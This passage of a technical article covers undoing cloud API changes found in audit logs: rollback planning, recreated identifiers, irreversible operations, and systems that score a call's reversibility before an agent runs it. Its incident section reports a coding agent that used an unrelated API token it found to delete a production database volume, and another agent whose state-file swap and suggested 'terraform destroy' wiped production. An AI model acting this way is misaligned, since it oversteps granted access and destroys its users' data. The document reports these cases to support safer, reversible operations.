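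Weber and colleagues also show a plan for a case much like call E. An administrator terminates server `i1`, which was running with the fixed address `e1`. The plan undeletes `i1`, starts it and associates `e1` with it. The last step is included because the checkpoint records the link between `i1` and `e1`, and the present state lacks it. The tool can undelete `i1` only because it had delayed the real deletion.

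### Failed steps and backup plans

An AWS call can fail halfway, so the model allows an action to have more than one outcome. This is the 2013 definition of deleting a disk, simplified from PDDL:

```
Delete-Volume (volume)
  Preconditions:
    the volume is available
    the volume has no unrecoverable failure
  Effect, one of:
    (a) the volume is deleted and no longer available
    (b) the volume has an unrecoverable failure
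```

AWS calls a disk "available" when it exists and isn't attached to a server. A disk must be available before it can be deleted, so the planner detaches an attached disk first. An unrecoverable failure is one that no API call can fix. For example, Wada and Weber describe resources that stay in the state "initializing" indefinitely and stop responding to calls, so a person has to intervene.

Because an action can end in several ways, the plan is a tree with a branch for each outcome. If a step fails but the goal can still be reached, the tool follows a backup branch. For example, if a new server gets stuck while starting, a backup branch could launch another one and continue from there. The planner doesn't try the same uncertain action on the same resource twice, because in its model a repeat gives the same result. This rules out retries that might work, such as repeating a call that failed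 because AWS was briefly overloaded, but it stops a plan from retrying forever.

Wada and Weber call a plan strong if it reaches the goal whatever happens, and weak if it only may reach it. In the model above, a plan that must delete a particular disk or start a particular server can't be strong, because either action can leave the resource in a state that no action can repair. Most realistic rollback plans are therefore weak unless the engineer leaves unrecoverable failures out of the model. The group did this for some of its analysis, including a separate check of which operations a customer can undo at all.

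### How fast planning is

Planning is PSPACE-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Weber and colleagues rely on a planner with good heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide the search towards promising actions. They tested about 70 planning problems in 2012, and their chart shows planning times below 2.5 seconds even for plans of around 60 steps.

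In their 2013 talk, the group said the longest plan they needed for practical use was 20 steps. Running a plan took much longer than finding it, at about 145 seconds for ten steps. At that rate, a 20-step plan would take nearly five minutes. Much of that time is presumably spent waiting for AWS to start and stop servers, which a faster planner wouldn't change. Running independent steps in parallel would help, and the group listed this as future work.

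Satyal, Weber and colleagues (2015) reported that the time the earlier system took to find a rollback plan eventually grew exponentially in larger cases, as is typical of planning. They split the search into parts that run in parallel and found that this effectively avoided the exponential growth.

Dividing the problem reduces the number of states the planner has to consider. For example, twenty facts that can each be true or false allow 2²⁰ states, or 1,048,576. If they belong to two unrelated groups of ten, the planner can handle each group separately, with 2¹⁰ states in each and 2,048 in total. Cloud accounts often contain groups like this, since restoring a web server rarely affects an unrelated database. The split is safe only if the groups are independent, because a hidden dependency could produce two plans that each work alone but fail together.

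The follow-up paper, *Rollback Mechanisms for Cloud Management APIs Using AI Planning* (2020), adds an "anytime" algorithm that runs across several machines. It gradually improves a plan until it finds the best one or runs out of time. This is useful during an outage, when an engineer may prefer a workable plan with two unnecessary steps now to a perfect one in ten minutes.

### What the planner needs that a log doesn't contain

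In this system, the planner's goal comes from a checkpoint that someone recorded before the changes. An audit log contains no checkpoint. An engineer can reconstruct one from earlier entries, but a missing fact can change the plan. If the reconstructed state of the web server lacks its fixed address, the planner will treat the goal as complete and produce a plan without `AssociateAddress`.

*CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, records the before-state one call at a time. Every tool has a "prepare" step that runs just before the change and saves whatever the inverse will need, because the change destroys that information. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves the database's structure and all its rows. These records capture more than the NICTA group's checkpoints, which didn't include the internal state of resources, such as the files on a disk. They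 also take more storage, and the method works only for agents that make all their changes through these tools.

The planner also needs a model of every operation it might use. The log shows that `DeleteVolume` succeeded on a disk, but not that the call requires the disk to be detached. When a call fails, the error may include the condition that the caller didn't meet, but an agent's session will rarely contain enough errors to build a model.

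Weber and colleagues wrote their model by hand. The full version in their 2013 talk had 35 actions, covering servers, disks, snapshots, fixed addresses, firewalls, scaling groups and tags. It had no actions for policies inside roles, so it couldn't have reversed call D. AWS offers thousands of operations, and the model needs updating whenever AWS changes how one of its modeled operations behaves. SagaLLM avoids this work by having a language model write the compensating actions, but the method doesn't guarantee that their preconditions are right.

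Companies that use Terraform already have a partial substitute for both. The code from before the session can serve as the goal, and Terraform's software for each cloud defines how to create, change and delete each type of resource. Terraform also works out the order from the references between resources, but it doesn't prepare backup plans. If a call fails, Terraform reports the error and skips the steps that depend on it, so the engineer has to fix the cause and run Terraform again.

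## Recreated resources with new identifiers, addresses and keys

When an engineer recreates a deleted resource, the provider assigns it new values, such as identifiers, addresses and keys, even if every setting matches the original. Programs and policies that used the old values no longer work. Recreation is usually a compensating call because it restores the configuration under a new identity.

In the constructed session, this problem affects only calls E and F. Reversing A and B means deleting what they created, and C changed a server that still exists. The engineer can put the policy from D back into its role under its old name, because an inline policy has no identifier of its own. A replacement for the disk in F would have a new identifier, but the engineer has no data to put on it.

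### Identifiers of servers, disks and firewalls

EC2 assigns the identifier of every server, disk and security group. Wada and Weber also list a server's DNS names among the values the cloud assigns.

A new server identifier can cut a website off from its visitors. A load balancer spreads traffic over the servers in a "target group", which can list them by identifier or by IP address, according to AWS's *Target groups for your Application Load Balancers*. If the group uses identifiers, a rebuilt server receives no traffic until someone registers it. However, AWS's *Register targets with your target group* says that if a scaling group is attached to the target group, AWS automatically registers the servers that the scaling group launches.

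A disk recreated from a snapshot also gets a new identifier, so a script that attaches the old disk by its identifier will fail. Before creating a disk, the engineer should check whether the old one survived. AWS's *How instance termination works* explains that disks attached after launch survive termination by default. Extra disks attached at launch also survive if the customer launched the server from the web console, but not from the command line. A surviving disk keeps its identifier and data, so the engineer only has to attach it to the new server.

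AWS won't delete a security group while a server uses it or while another group's rule in the same network refers to it. Deleting a group therefore breaks only references that AWS doesn't check, such as those in Terraform code and saved launch settings. The engineer can give the new group the old name, but this doesn't repair references that use the old identifier.

### Addresses and endpoints

An engineer can sometimes get a released fixed IP address back. AWS's *Release an Elastic IP address* gives two conditions: AWS must not have given the address to another account, and the recovery must not take the customer over its address limit. The call is an ordinary allocation that specifies the old address:

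```
AllocateAddress
  Domain: vpc
  Address: 203.0.113.25
```

The log entry for the release may not contain this address, because `ReleaseAddress` can identify it by an allocation ID such as `eipalloc-0eee`. The engineer can find the address in the logged response to the original `AllocateAddress` call. If that entry is too old to still be in the log, the website's DNS record probably still contains the address.

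AWS announced this kind of recovery in *Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (VPC) now allows customers to recover accidentally released EIPs* (2017) and advised customers to try it as soon as possible, so the engineer should make this call before working out how to rebuild the server. The address returns without its tags, and its allocation ID may differ from the old one, so the engineer should take the ID from the response.

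If another customer already has the address, visitors' requests go to that customer's server until someone changes the DNS record. AWS also tells customers to update any servers or devices that communicate with the address. For example, if a business partner's firewall admits only the old address, it would block the rebuilt server and admit the other customer's.

A customer can recover only fixed addresses. Customers can't convert an automatically assigned public address into a fixed one, according to AWS's help site, AWS re:Post.

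Private addresses, which servers use inside a network, are easier to restore. The launch response normally contains the old address, and the engineer can request it in the new `RunInstances` call if no other server in the subnet has taken it. This can also restore the server's private DNS name, which may contain the address, as in `ip-10-24-34-0.us-west-2.compute.internal`, an example from AWS's *Understanding EC2 instance hostnames and domains*. In subnets that use only IPv4, AWS always bases the name on the address. In subnets that also use IPv6, the customer can choose to base it on the server's identifier, and then the old name is lost.

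Other services generate part of the address that clients use:

- Route 53, AWS's DNS service, assigns a set of name servers to each domain's records. If an agent deletes the records and an engineer recreates them, Route 53 usually assigns a different set. The company that registered the domain still directs visitors to the old set, so the site stays unreachable until someone updates the registration.
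- API Gateway, a service for publishing APIs, puts a generated identifier in each API's default web address. Clients that stored that address need the new one, unless they used a domain name belonging to the company.
- A database in RDS is easier to replace. Its endpoint contains the name the customer chose and a part that is fixed for the account and region, so a new database with the old name gets the old endpoint.

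### AWS roles recreated under the same name

A role's Amazon Resource Name (ARN) consists mainly of the account number and the role's name, as in `arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/report-builder`. If an engineer recreates a deleted role under its old name, the new role has the same ARN. But AWS also gives each role an internal principal ID, and the new role's ID is different.

AWS describes how this breaks a trust policy, which determines who may use a role. Suppose a partner company lets `report-builder` use a role in the partner's account:

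1. The partner saves a trust policy that contains the ARN of `report-builder`. AWS stores the role's principal ID instead, but displays the ARN whenever the partner views the policy.
2. An agent deletes `report-builder`. AWS can no longer translate the ID, so the policy now displays the ID itself.
3. An engineer recreates `report-builder`. The new role's ID doesn't match the stored one, so AWS refuses it access.
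4. The partner replaces the old ID in the policy with the ARN and saves it. AWS stores the new role's ID, and access works again.

AWS uses principal IDs to prevent people from gaining a role's privileges by deleting and recreating it. An engineer who recreates a deleted role as a legitimate repair has to get past the same protection.

The same thing happens with users. AWS re:Post's *Unable to access the S3 bucket after the IAM user was recreated* describes a customer who expected a bucket policy to cover a recreated user because the username was unchanged. AWS denied access until the customer put the user's ARN back into the policy. Frichette's *Why Recreating an IAM Role Doesn't Restore Trust* warns software companies in particular that recreating a role can disrupt cross-account access and integrations with other firms. A company that recreated a role with access to 500 customers' accounts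 would have to ask all 500 to edit a policy.

According to AWS re:Post, these leftover IDs start with `AROA` for roles and `AIDA` for users, so an engineer can search the account's policies for them. CloudTrail can help match each ID to a name, because the response to `CreateRole` contains both, as do entries for calls the role made.

Some policies grant access by name instead. AWS doesn't convert ARNs in the `aws:PrincipalArn` condition, so a permission based on that condition applies to the new role without repair. Matching by name can also give access to the wrong person. AWS's *Use user IDs in IAM policies for access control and automation* describes a case where John Doe leaves a company and Jane Doe later receives his username, `j.doe`. Policies based on the username then give her all of John's permissions.

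Roles created by IAM Identity Center, AWS's service for staff sign-in, can lose access under either kind of policy. AWS adds a unique suffix to each role's name. If an agent deletes every assignment of a permission set in an account, AWS also deletes the role, and assigning the permission set again creates a role with a different suffix and therefore a different ARN.

### Google service accounts recreated under the same email address

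Google service accounts work similarly, but Google lets customers restore a deleted account. Suppose an agent deletes the deployment program's account, `deploy@example-project.iam.gserviceaccount.com`. According to Google Cloud's *Delete and undelete service accounts*, a new account with that address is a separate identity with none of the old account's roles. If the engineer undeletes the old account instead, it keeps its identity and roles.

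Undeleting requires the account's 21-digit numeric ID, which the log entry for the deletion contains:

```
methodName: google.iam.admin.v1.DeleteServiceAccount
resourceName: projects/-/serviceAccounts/123456789012345678901
```

This account deletion is one of the few deletions whose log entry contains everything the inverse call needs, including the account's ID. The ID also appears after `?uid=` in access policies that still list the deleted account.

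Undeleting a Google Cloud service account is a better repair than recreating it, but Google won't undelete an account while another has the same email address. An engineer who has already created a replacement must delete it first, and any roles that colleagues granted to the replacement don't carry over to the original.

Google permanently removes a deleted account after 30 days, but its role bindings can remain in policies for up to 60 days. In between, the engineer can create a new account and grant it the roles in the leftover bindings. Once the bindings are gone, the engineer has to find the roles in earlier `SetIamPolicy` entries.

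### Keys

Programs sign their AWS calls with an access key, which consists of an ID and a secret. AWS returns the secret only once, in the response to `CreateAccessKey`, and keeps it out of the log. If an agent deletes an access key, the engineer can create another with the same permissions for the same user, but every program with a stored copy of the old key fails until someone replaces that copy. If the agent only deactivated the key, the engineer can reactivate it and the stored copies work again.

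An engineer can restore a deleted key pair, which staff use to log in to servers, if someone still has the old private key. The engineer computes the public key from it and uploads that under the old name with `ImportKeyPair`. `CreateKeyPair`, the obvious inverse of the deletion, would generate a new private key that doesn't match the copies on engineers' laptops.

A Linux server also has its own SSH host keys, which prove its identity to computers that log in and which those computers store the first time they connect. Many Linux images use a program called cloud-init to configure the server when it starts. cloud-init's *First boot determination* explains that the program has to recognise when an old disk has been attached to a new server, because a new server needs its own configuration. When cloud-init detects this, it also replaces the host keys. So even a server rebuilt from a perfect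 snapshot of its disk normally has new host keys, and automated logins that check for the old key will fail.

cloud-init does this because people often launch several servers from one snapshot, and the servers shouldn't share keys, according to a developer's reply to bug 1945196 on Launchpad, a site for software projects. A setting called `ssh_deletekeys` turns it off. For a one-for-one replacement, keeping the old keys is reasonable, as long as nobody has copied them.

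A new encryption key can't decrypt data encrypted with the old one. In KMS, AWS's key management service, this problem may go unnoticed for a while because programs often refer to a key by an alias, which the engineer can point to the new key. The programs then encrypt new files without trouble and fail only when they try to read an old one. AWS waits before it finally deletes a KMS key, so the engineer should cancel the deletion during that period instead of creating a replacement.

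### Bucket names that someone else can take

Most of these problems don't affect storage buckets, because Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, identifies them by name. If the engineer recreates a bucket under its old name, programs and policies that refer to it will work again, but its files will still be missing.

A deleted bucket's name may not be available when the bucket is recreated. According to AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets*, a bucket's name must by default be unique across all customers in a large group of AWS regions, and a deleted bucket's name becomes available to all of them. If another customer has taken it, `CreateBucket` fails with `BucketAlreadyExists`.

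The new owner may then receive requests meant for the old bucket. AWS's *Deleting a general purpose bucket* warns that these can include logs from the former owner's load balancers. The new owner could also serve altered files to programs that still download from the bucket. Programs can use the "bucket owner condition" to make S3 reject a request if the bucket belongs to an unexpected account.

AWS re:Post advises waiting at least 48 hours before recreating a bucket, because S3 may not have finished deleting the old one. But another customer can claim the name as soon as it becomes available. An engineer who needs the name should keep trying to recreate the bucket during those 48 hours, since a failed attempt changes nothing.

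In March 2026, AWS introduced bucket names that only one account can ever use (*Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets*, 2026). They end with the account number, the region and `-an`, as in `invoices-111122223333-us-west-2-an`. This is an option for new buckets, so many existing ones will still have names that others can take once the bucket is deleted. For those, AWS recommends emptying an unwanted bucket and keeping it.

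### The rebuilt web server from call E

Suppose the engineer has rebuilt the web server, allocated an address and linked the two. These values can differ from the original's:

| Value | In the rebuilt server | What a difference breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Server identifier | Always new | Load balancer registration by identifier, alarms, scripts, permissions limited to the old server |
| Fixed public address | The old one if AWS can still return it | DNS records and partners' firewalls |
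| Allocation ID of that address | Whatever the response contains | Scripts and Terraform code that use the old ID |
| Tags on that address | Missing until someone adds them again | Cost reports and scripts that search by tag |
| Public DNS name | Follows the public address | Clients that stored the old name |
| Private address | The old one if requested and free | Other servers' settings, firewall rules, load balancer registration by address |
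| Private DNS name | Follows the private address or the server identifier | Other servers' settings |
| IPv6 address, if it had one | The old one if requested and free | DNS records and firewall rules |
| Network interface identifier | New | Monitoring and network routes that use the old interface |
| Main disk identifier | New | Backup jobs that list disks by identifier |
| SSH host keys | New by default | Automated logins |
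| Launch time | New | Almost nothing |

In the best case, visitors notice no difference, because the server has the old public address and the DNS record is correct again. Call E still has no inverse. The server identifier is always new, and the contents of the old main disk and the server's memory are lost unless someone kept a copy.

### Keeping a table of old and new values

A program can handle most of these differences with a table that pairs each old value with its replacement:

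1. Before recreating a resource, collect its old server-assigned values from the log.
2. After each creation call, add the new values from the response to the table.
3. Before each remaining inverse call, replace any old values in its arguments.
4. Search for the old values in policies, DNS, code and settings.
5. Update the references that the company controls, and test them.
6. List the rest, with the owner, the old value and the new one.

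Suppose another customer has taken the web server's public address, and a new server in the same subnet has taken its private one. The table for call E would include these rows:

| Type | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Server | `i-0eee` | `i-0new` |
| Address allocation | `eipalloc-0eee` | `eipalloc-0new` |
| Public address | 203.0.113.25 | 198.51.100.40 |
| Private address | 10.0.1.20 | 10.0.1.57 |

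The program can now rewrite the logged call that linked the address to the server:

```
Logged:     AssociateAddress  eipalloc-0eee, i-0eee
Rewritten:  AssociateAddress  eipalloc-0new, i-0new
```

Let *m*(*x*) be the new value for *x* if the table has one, and *x* itself otherwise. The program replaces each argument *x* of an inverse call with *m*(*x*). If someone has rebuilt the server once before, the log may contain an even older identifier, and the program has to use the table to look up the second identifier from the first, then the third from the second.

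The program should replace an old value only where it was meant to refer to the web server, because other resources can reuse addresses. The address 10.0.1.20 now belongs to a different server, and a colleague may since have added a firewall rule for that server. The engineer therefore has to check when and why each reference was made.

A recreated role keeps its ARN but gets a new principal ID, so the table should pair the old ID with the new one. To repair a policy, the engineer recreates the role, then enters its ARN in the policy and saves the policy so that AWS stores the new ID.

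The places to search, and the people who can make the changes, vary:

| Place | What to look for | Who can update it |
|---|---|---|
| Policies in the account | Old identifiers, and IDs that start with `AROA` or `AIDA` | The engineer |
| DNS records | Old addresses and endpoints | Whoever manages the domain |
| Terraform code, scripts and settings files | Any old value | The code's owners |
| Policies in other companies' accounts | The old role's principal ID | Those companies |
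| Partners' firewalls | The old public address | The partners |

Terraform keeps its own list of the resources it manages. If that list still contains `i-0eee`, the next run will find the server missing and create another, leaving the company with two. The engineer should replace `i-0eee` with `i-0new` in the list before that run.

The engineer can't read policies in another company's account, but can search CloudTrail for successful `AssumeRole` calls by the deleted role. Each logged call contains the ARN of the role it assumed, which identifies an account whose trust policies may need editing. The search will miss accounts that the role didn't use during the period the log covers.

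Searching will miss some references. Watching the log for new "access denied" errors from callers that used to succeed can reveal broken permissions, but not programs that still use an old address, because that traffic doesn't go through AWS's API.

### Accepting a difference

An engineer can accept a new value if nothing uses the old one or if every reference to it has been updated. Weber and colleagues point out that restoring every property is often impossible and may be unnecessary. In their example, new creation times do no harm when an engineer reverses a change to the size of a website's server layer.

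Whether a difference matters therefore depends on the customer. Wada and Weber suggest asking a specific question, such as whether the customer can again have a server from the same image, or one with the same public DNS name. After a server is terminated, the first may be possible but not the second. A new server identifier is harmless for a batch job that finds its servers by tag, but if a load balancer lists servers by identifier, the new server won't receive traffic.

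Data61 concluded in 2014 that most changes to EC2 resources can be undone if public DNS names, internal addresses and start times are allowed to differ. At the time, all three changed whenever a customer stopped a server. A server now keeps its internal address when someone stops and restarts it, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes*.

### Restoring the original

Restoring a soft-deleted resource can make the repair unnecessary, because the original may return with its old identity, as a Google service account does. An engineer should therefore check whether the original can be restored before creating a replacement, especially one that would reuse its name.

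AWS has no soft delete for terminated servers, but stopping a server has a similar effect:

| Property | After stopping and restarting | After termination |
|---|---|---|
| Server identifier | Kept | Lost |
| Private address and IPv6 address | Kept | Lost |
| Fixed public address | Still linked | Unlinked |
| Automatically assigned public address | Usually replaced | Lost |
| Main disk | Kept | Deleted by default |
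| Data on temporary disks in the host computer | Erased | Erased |

When Data61's undo tool delays a resource's deletion, the customer keeps paying for the resource. Stopping a server is cheaper, because AWS charges for its disks and fixed address but not for the server itself. The agent in call E had instructions to cut costs. Stopping the web server would have achieved most of the saving, and `StartInstances` could have reversed the change.

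## Operations that no later call can reverse

The CloudTrail entry for call F, which deleted a disk, contains the disk's identifier and shows that the call succeeded. If a Recycle Bin retention rule had covered the disk, the engineer could have restored it after the same call. An audit entry rarely shows whether an operation is irreversible, so the engineer has to check the provider's documentation and the settings the account had at the time of the call.

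Operations can be irreversible for several reasons, and the reason determines what the engineer can still try.

### Destroyed data and keys

Call F destroyed the only copy of the disk's contents. If the log goes back far enough, the earlier `CreateVolume` entry gives the disk's size and type, so the engineer can create an empty disk like it. If that entry contains a `snapshotId`, the disk began as a copy of that snapshot, and the engineer can restore those starting contents if the snapshot still exists. The engineer cannot recover anything that programs wrote to the disk afterwards.

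Whether an engineer can recover a deleted file from a storage bucket depends on the bucket's settings and on the request. In an S3 bucket without versioning, `DeleteObject` permanently deletes the file. With versioning on, the same call only adds a marker that hides the file, and the engineer can restore the file by deleting the marker. But if the request includes a version identifier, S3 permanently deletes that version. Google Cloud Storage keeps deleted files for seven days by default, so the engineer can restore them during that time unless the customer has turned the feature off.

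Destroying an encryption key makes any data encrypted under it unreadable, including backups, without changing the data itself. For a KMS key, `ScheduleKeyDeletion` starts a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, during which programs can't use the key. `CancelKeyDeletion` stops the deletion but leaves the key disabled, so the engineer also has to call `EnableKey`. An engineer reviewing a bad session should look for `ScheduleKeyDeletion` first, because they can cancel the deletion only before the waiting period ends.

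### Disclosure, messages and purchases

If an agent reads a password with `GetSecretValue` and pastes it into a public code repository, no later call can undo the disclosure to anyone who has seen it. The engineer can only make a compensating call that changes the password. The disclosure is also easy to miss, because CloudTrail marks `GetSecretValue` as read-only, and an engineer looking for changes to reverse will filter out reads. Finding disclosures takes a separate search for reads of secrets and other sensitive data.

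In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) describe a program that monitors an agent as it works. Once the agent has read any data, the program treats every call that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded agent runs, including 29 in which an attacker had succeeded and they could identify the harmful call. The program would have stopped all 29 calls to ask for approval, while a simpler rule that separated reads from writes would have stopped 18. The program caught the other 11 because it treats retrieving a web page as a possible leak. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule.

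Making a storage bucket public also discloses its contents. The engineer can restore the old policy exactly, but that doesn't recall any copies strangers downloaded while the bucket was public. The engineer may not be able to tell whether anyone did, since CloudTrail doesn't log file reads by default.

Waghmare and Sufi class a message deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. They don't extend this to incidental notifications. If changing a setting also triggers an email to a colleague, they classify the call by whether the setting can be restored.

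Purchases vary more in how reversible they are. An agent with instructions to cut costs, like the one in the constructed session, might well commit the company to one or three years of server use in return for a discount. AWS sells these commitments as Reserved Instances and Savings Plans. Customers can't cancel a Reserved Instance, although they can sometimes resell it. They can return a small Savings Plan, but only within seven days of buying it and in the same calendar month.

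### Settings designed to be permanent

Some settings are designed to be irreversible. S3's Object Lock has a "compliance" mode in which no user, including the account's owner, can delete a locked file version or shorten its retention period. Google Cloud Storage lets a customer lock a bucket's retention policy, and can then lengthen the retention period but never shorten it or remove the policy. Companies use these locks to satisfy regulators and to protect backups from intruders, and the locks protect backups equally well from a careless agent.

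An agent can also apply a lock by mistake. Suppose it sets a bucket's default to compliance mode for ten years, and programs upload 10 terabytes before anyone notices. The engineer can change the default for future uploads, but AWS won't unlock the files already uploaded, even though the log entry contains everything about the change. At $23 per terabyte per month, storing those files for ten years would cost $27,600.

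### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an API token in an unrelated file and sent this request:

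```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The volume held the production database. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Railway's *Backups* lists retention periods of 6 days for daily backups, 27 days for weekly ones and 89 days for monthly ones, but these did not protect the backups once the volume was gone. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

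In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the `volumeDelete` call and reports that the customer has all its data back. He explains that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up any backups, which suggests that the data came from one of those, though he doesn't say so outright.

No audit log could have replaced that copy, because the request contained only a volume identifier and the rental companies' reservations had reached the database through PocketOS's own software, not through Railway's API. The payment company's records were more useful than any cloud log because they described the bookings.

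Railway had treated the same operation as final eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a customer who had called `volumeDelete` on the wrong volume asked whether any internal backup could help. A Railway employee answered that the call deletes data immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. For the purpose of building inverse calls, the operation was irreversible, because the customer had no call that could restore the volume. PocketOS recovered through an action available only to Railway's staff.

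After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to deletions made through the API, so the same request can now be reversed within that time.

The new window doesn't cover everything that can destroy a database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), a customer asked Railway for the same help after a database command deleted a whole set of tables. According to the accepted reply, Railway's safeguards cover volume deletion, but here the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. The customer turned to the write-ahead log, where Postgres records changes to the data itself. This log can contain data that an audit log lacks, but Postgres normally discards old parts of it, so it may not go back far enough.

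### DataTalks.Club and AWS, February 2026

A similar deletion happened on AWS two months earlier. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free programming courses, described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. He was using the coding agent Claude Code and Terraform to add a new website to the AWS set-up that also ran his course platform.

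The deletion resulted from several steps:

1. Grigorev had moved to a new laptop without Terraform's state file, its list of the resources it manages. Terraform therefore found nothing on its list and began to create everything again.
2. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop. The agent unpacked it and replaced the new state file with the old one, which listed the production system.
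4. The agent suggested that `terraform destroy` would be simpler than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev, who hadn't noticed the switch, let it run.

Terraform deleted the network, the load balancers, the servers and the database, which contained two and a half years of students' work. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he didn't panic at first because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m., but then he found that the backups were gone too.

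Terraform destroys an RDS database by calling `DeleteDBInstance`. The `SkipFinalSnapshot` parameter controls whether AWS takes a last snapshot, and `DeleteAutomatedBackups` controls whether AWS deletes the nightly backups, which it does by default. With different values, the same call would have left a recoverable copy. AWS's support staff told Grigorev that the request had clearly specified deleting everything.

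Grigorev could rebuild most of the system himself because his Terraform code described the network and load balancers, but he needed AWS's help to recover the data. AWS's list of database events showed that the 2 a.m. backup had existed, but the entry did not lead to a backup he could open. He upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS found a snapshot that he could not see. It appeared in his account 24 hours after the deletion, and one restored table had 1,943,200 rows.

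Both companies recovered their data from internal provider copies that they couldn't see and hadn't been promised. After a destructive call, it's worth asking the provider at once whether it has such a copy, because it may not last. Letting an agent delete anything on the assumption that a copy exists would be unwise.

### Asking a planner for a way back

Weber and colleagues wanted administrators to know before making a call whether they could undo it. Their undoability checker uses the same kind of planner as their undo tool. For each operation and each state in which it could run, the checker works out every possible outcome, then has the planner search for a sequence of calls from each outcome back to the starting state. If the search fails for even one outcome, the operation isn't undoable.

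Many AWS operations would fail this test if every property had to return, so the administrator lists the ones that must, and the checker ignores the rest. Let *K* be the set of properties on the list, and write *s*|*K* for the part of state *s* that those properties describe. An action in state *s* is then undoable if, from every possible outcome, some plan reaches a state *t* with

*t*|*K* = *s*|*K*.

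Stopping a server passes this test if *K* contains only its machine type and disks, but can fail if *K* also contains an automatically assigned public address. The administrator could make any operation pass by dropping enough properties from *K*, so Wada and Weber define a best choice as one that makes the system undoable but would no longer do so if any one dropped property were put back.

The checker solved 1,330 planning problems on the group's model of 35 AWS actions in 11.0 seconds, or about eight milliseconds each. Administrators can reuse the result until they change the list of properties. The time measures the checker's speed and isn't evidence that AWS operations are reversible. Before the test, the group had removed unrecoverable failures and a few properties from the model and added delayed deletions that could be undone.

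An administrator can use the checker in two ways. Checking every possible state in advance may reject an operation because of a situation that never arises. Checking only the current state just before a call gives the answer the administrator needs, but the program first has to read the account's state, which takes time.

The advance check can't try every state, because there may be infinitely many, so it builds a smaller set from the conditions and effects of the relevant actions. Daum, Weber and colleagues later pointed out that an operation can therefore pass the check without being undoable. Their method gives the planner all the unknown facts at once and lets the plan branch after checking them.

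They also propose a looser test, which a plan passes if every fact that was true before is true again, even if new facts are true as well. This works badly for security settings. Unless the model includes "port 22 is closed" as a separate fact, every earlier fact is still true after call A opens port 22, so the call passes the test without any reversal.

All these tests cover only the effects in the planner's model, so the planner would classify opening port 22 as reversible even if an intruder had already used the port.

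### Grading calls before they run

Other systems use hand-written labels for each operation, which can cover effects outside the account. *POLAR* sorts operations into five tiers and gives each call a score *φ* between 0 and 1. A call with an exact inverse scores *w*, the label writer's confidence in that inverse. If the inverse works only under a stated condition, the call scores *w* when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A call that can only be compensated for scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is the share lost, for example to a cancellation fee. Operations that permanently use something up, or that have effects outside the system, score 0.

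The score of a sequence is that of its weakest step. Take three calls from the constructed session, with invented weights:

| Call | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, opening a port | Exact inverse, *w* = 1 | 1 |
| B, starting a server | Compensating call, *w* = 0.95, *l* = 0.1 | 0.855 |
| F, deleting a disk | Uses up the data | 0 |

POLAR refuses anything that scores below 0.80, so it would allow A and B together but refuse a sequence that included F. Averaging the scores would be dangerous because if an agent made 20 perfectly reversible calls and then deleted the disk, the average would be 0.95 and POLAR would approve the deletion.

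In tests on simulated customer service tasks, with six models in three areas of business, POLAR improved the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models did better on airline bookings, by 0.11 to 0.18 points. Retail scores mostly fell, and for GPT-OSS-120B, one of the stronger models, they dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked many returns and exchanges, which customers often request, because they have effects outside the system.

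The search for inverses may have contributed little even to the airline gains. In one test, the researchers left only the exact-inverse tier active. The airline labels contain no exact inverses, so the program refused nearly every change, but the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. The scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so they don't show whether POLAR makes agents safer.

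Waghmare and Sufi also use five classes, but theirs separate recovery that the agent's own account can carry out from recovery that depends on someone else:

| Effect of the call | POLAR | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Not scored | R0, no effect |
| Another call restores the old state | T1, or T2 if it depends on a condition | R1, restorable |
| Another call offsets it at a known cost | T3 | R2, compensable |
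| Recovery needs a person or an outside process | No separate tier | R3, hard to recover |
| Destroys something for good | T4 | R4, irreversible |
| Takes effect outside the system | T5 | R4 for disclosures; other effects vary |

To count as restorable, a call has to meet three conditions:

- Someone or something has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The caller already has permission to write it back without anyone's help.
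- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log can help only with the first condition. The PocketOS and DataTalks.Club deletions did not meet the second, because copies existed but only the providers could restore them. In hindsight both deletions belong in R3, but someone classifying the calls beforehand would have had good reason to choose R4.

The classes also don't measure how hard it is to build an inverse call. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access in R3 as a rule, so call A would belong there even though its log entry supplies every argument of the inverse. This classification makes sense for deciding whether an agent should ask before acting, since an open port can do harm before anyone closes it.

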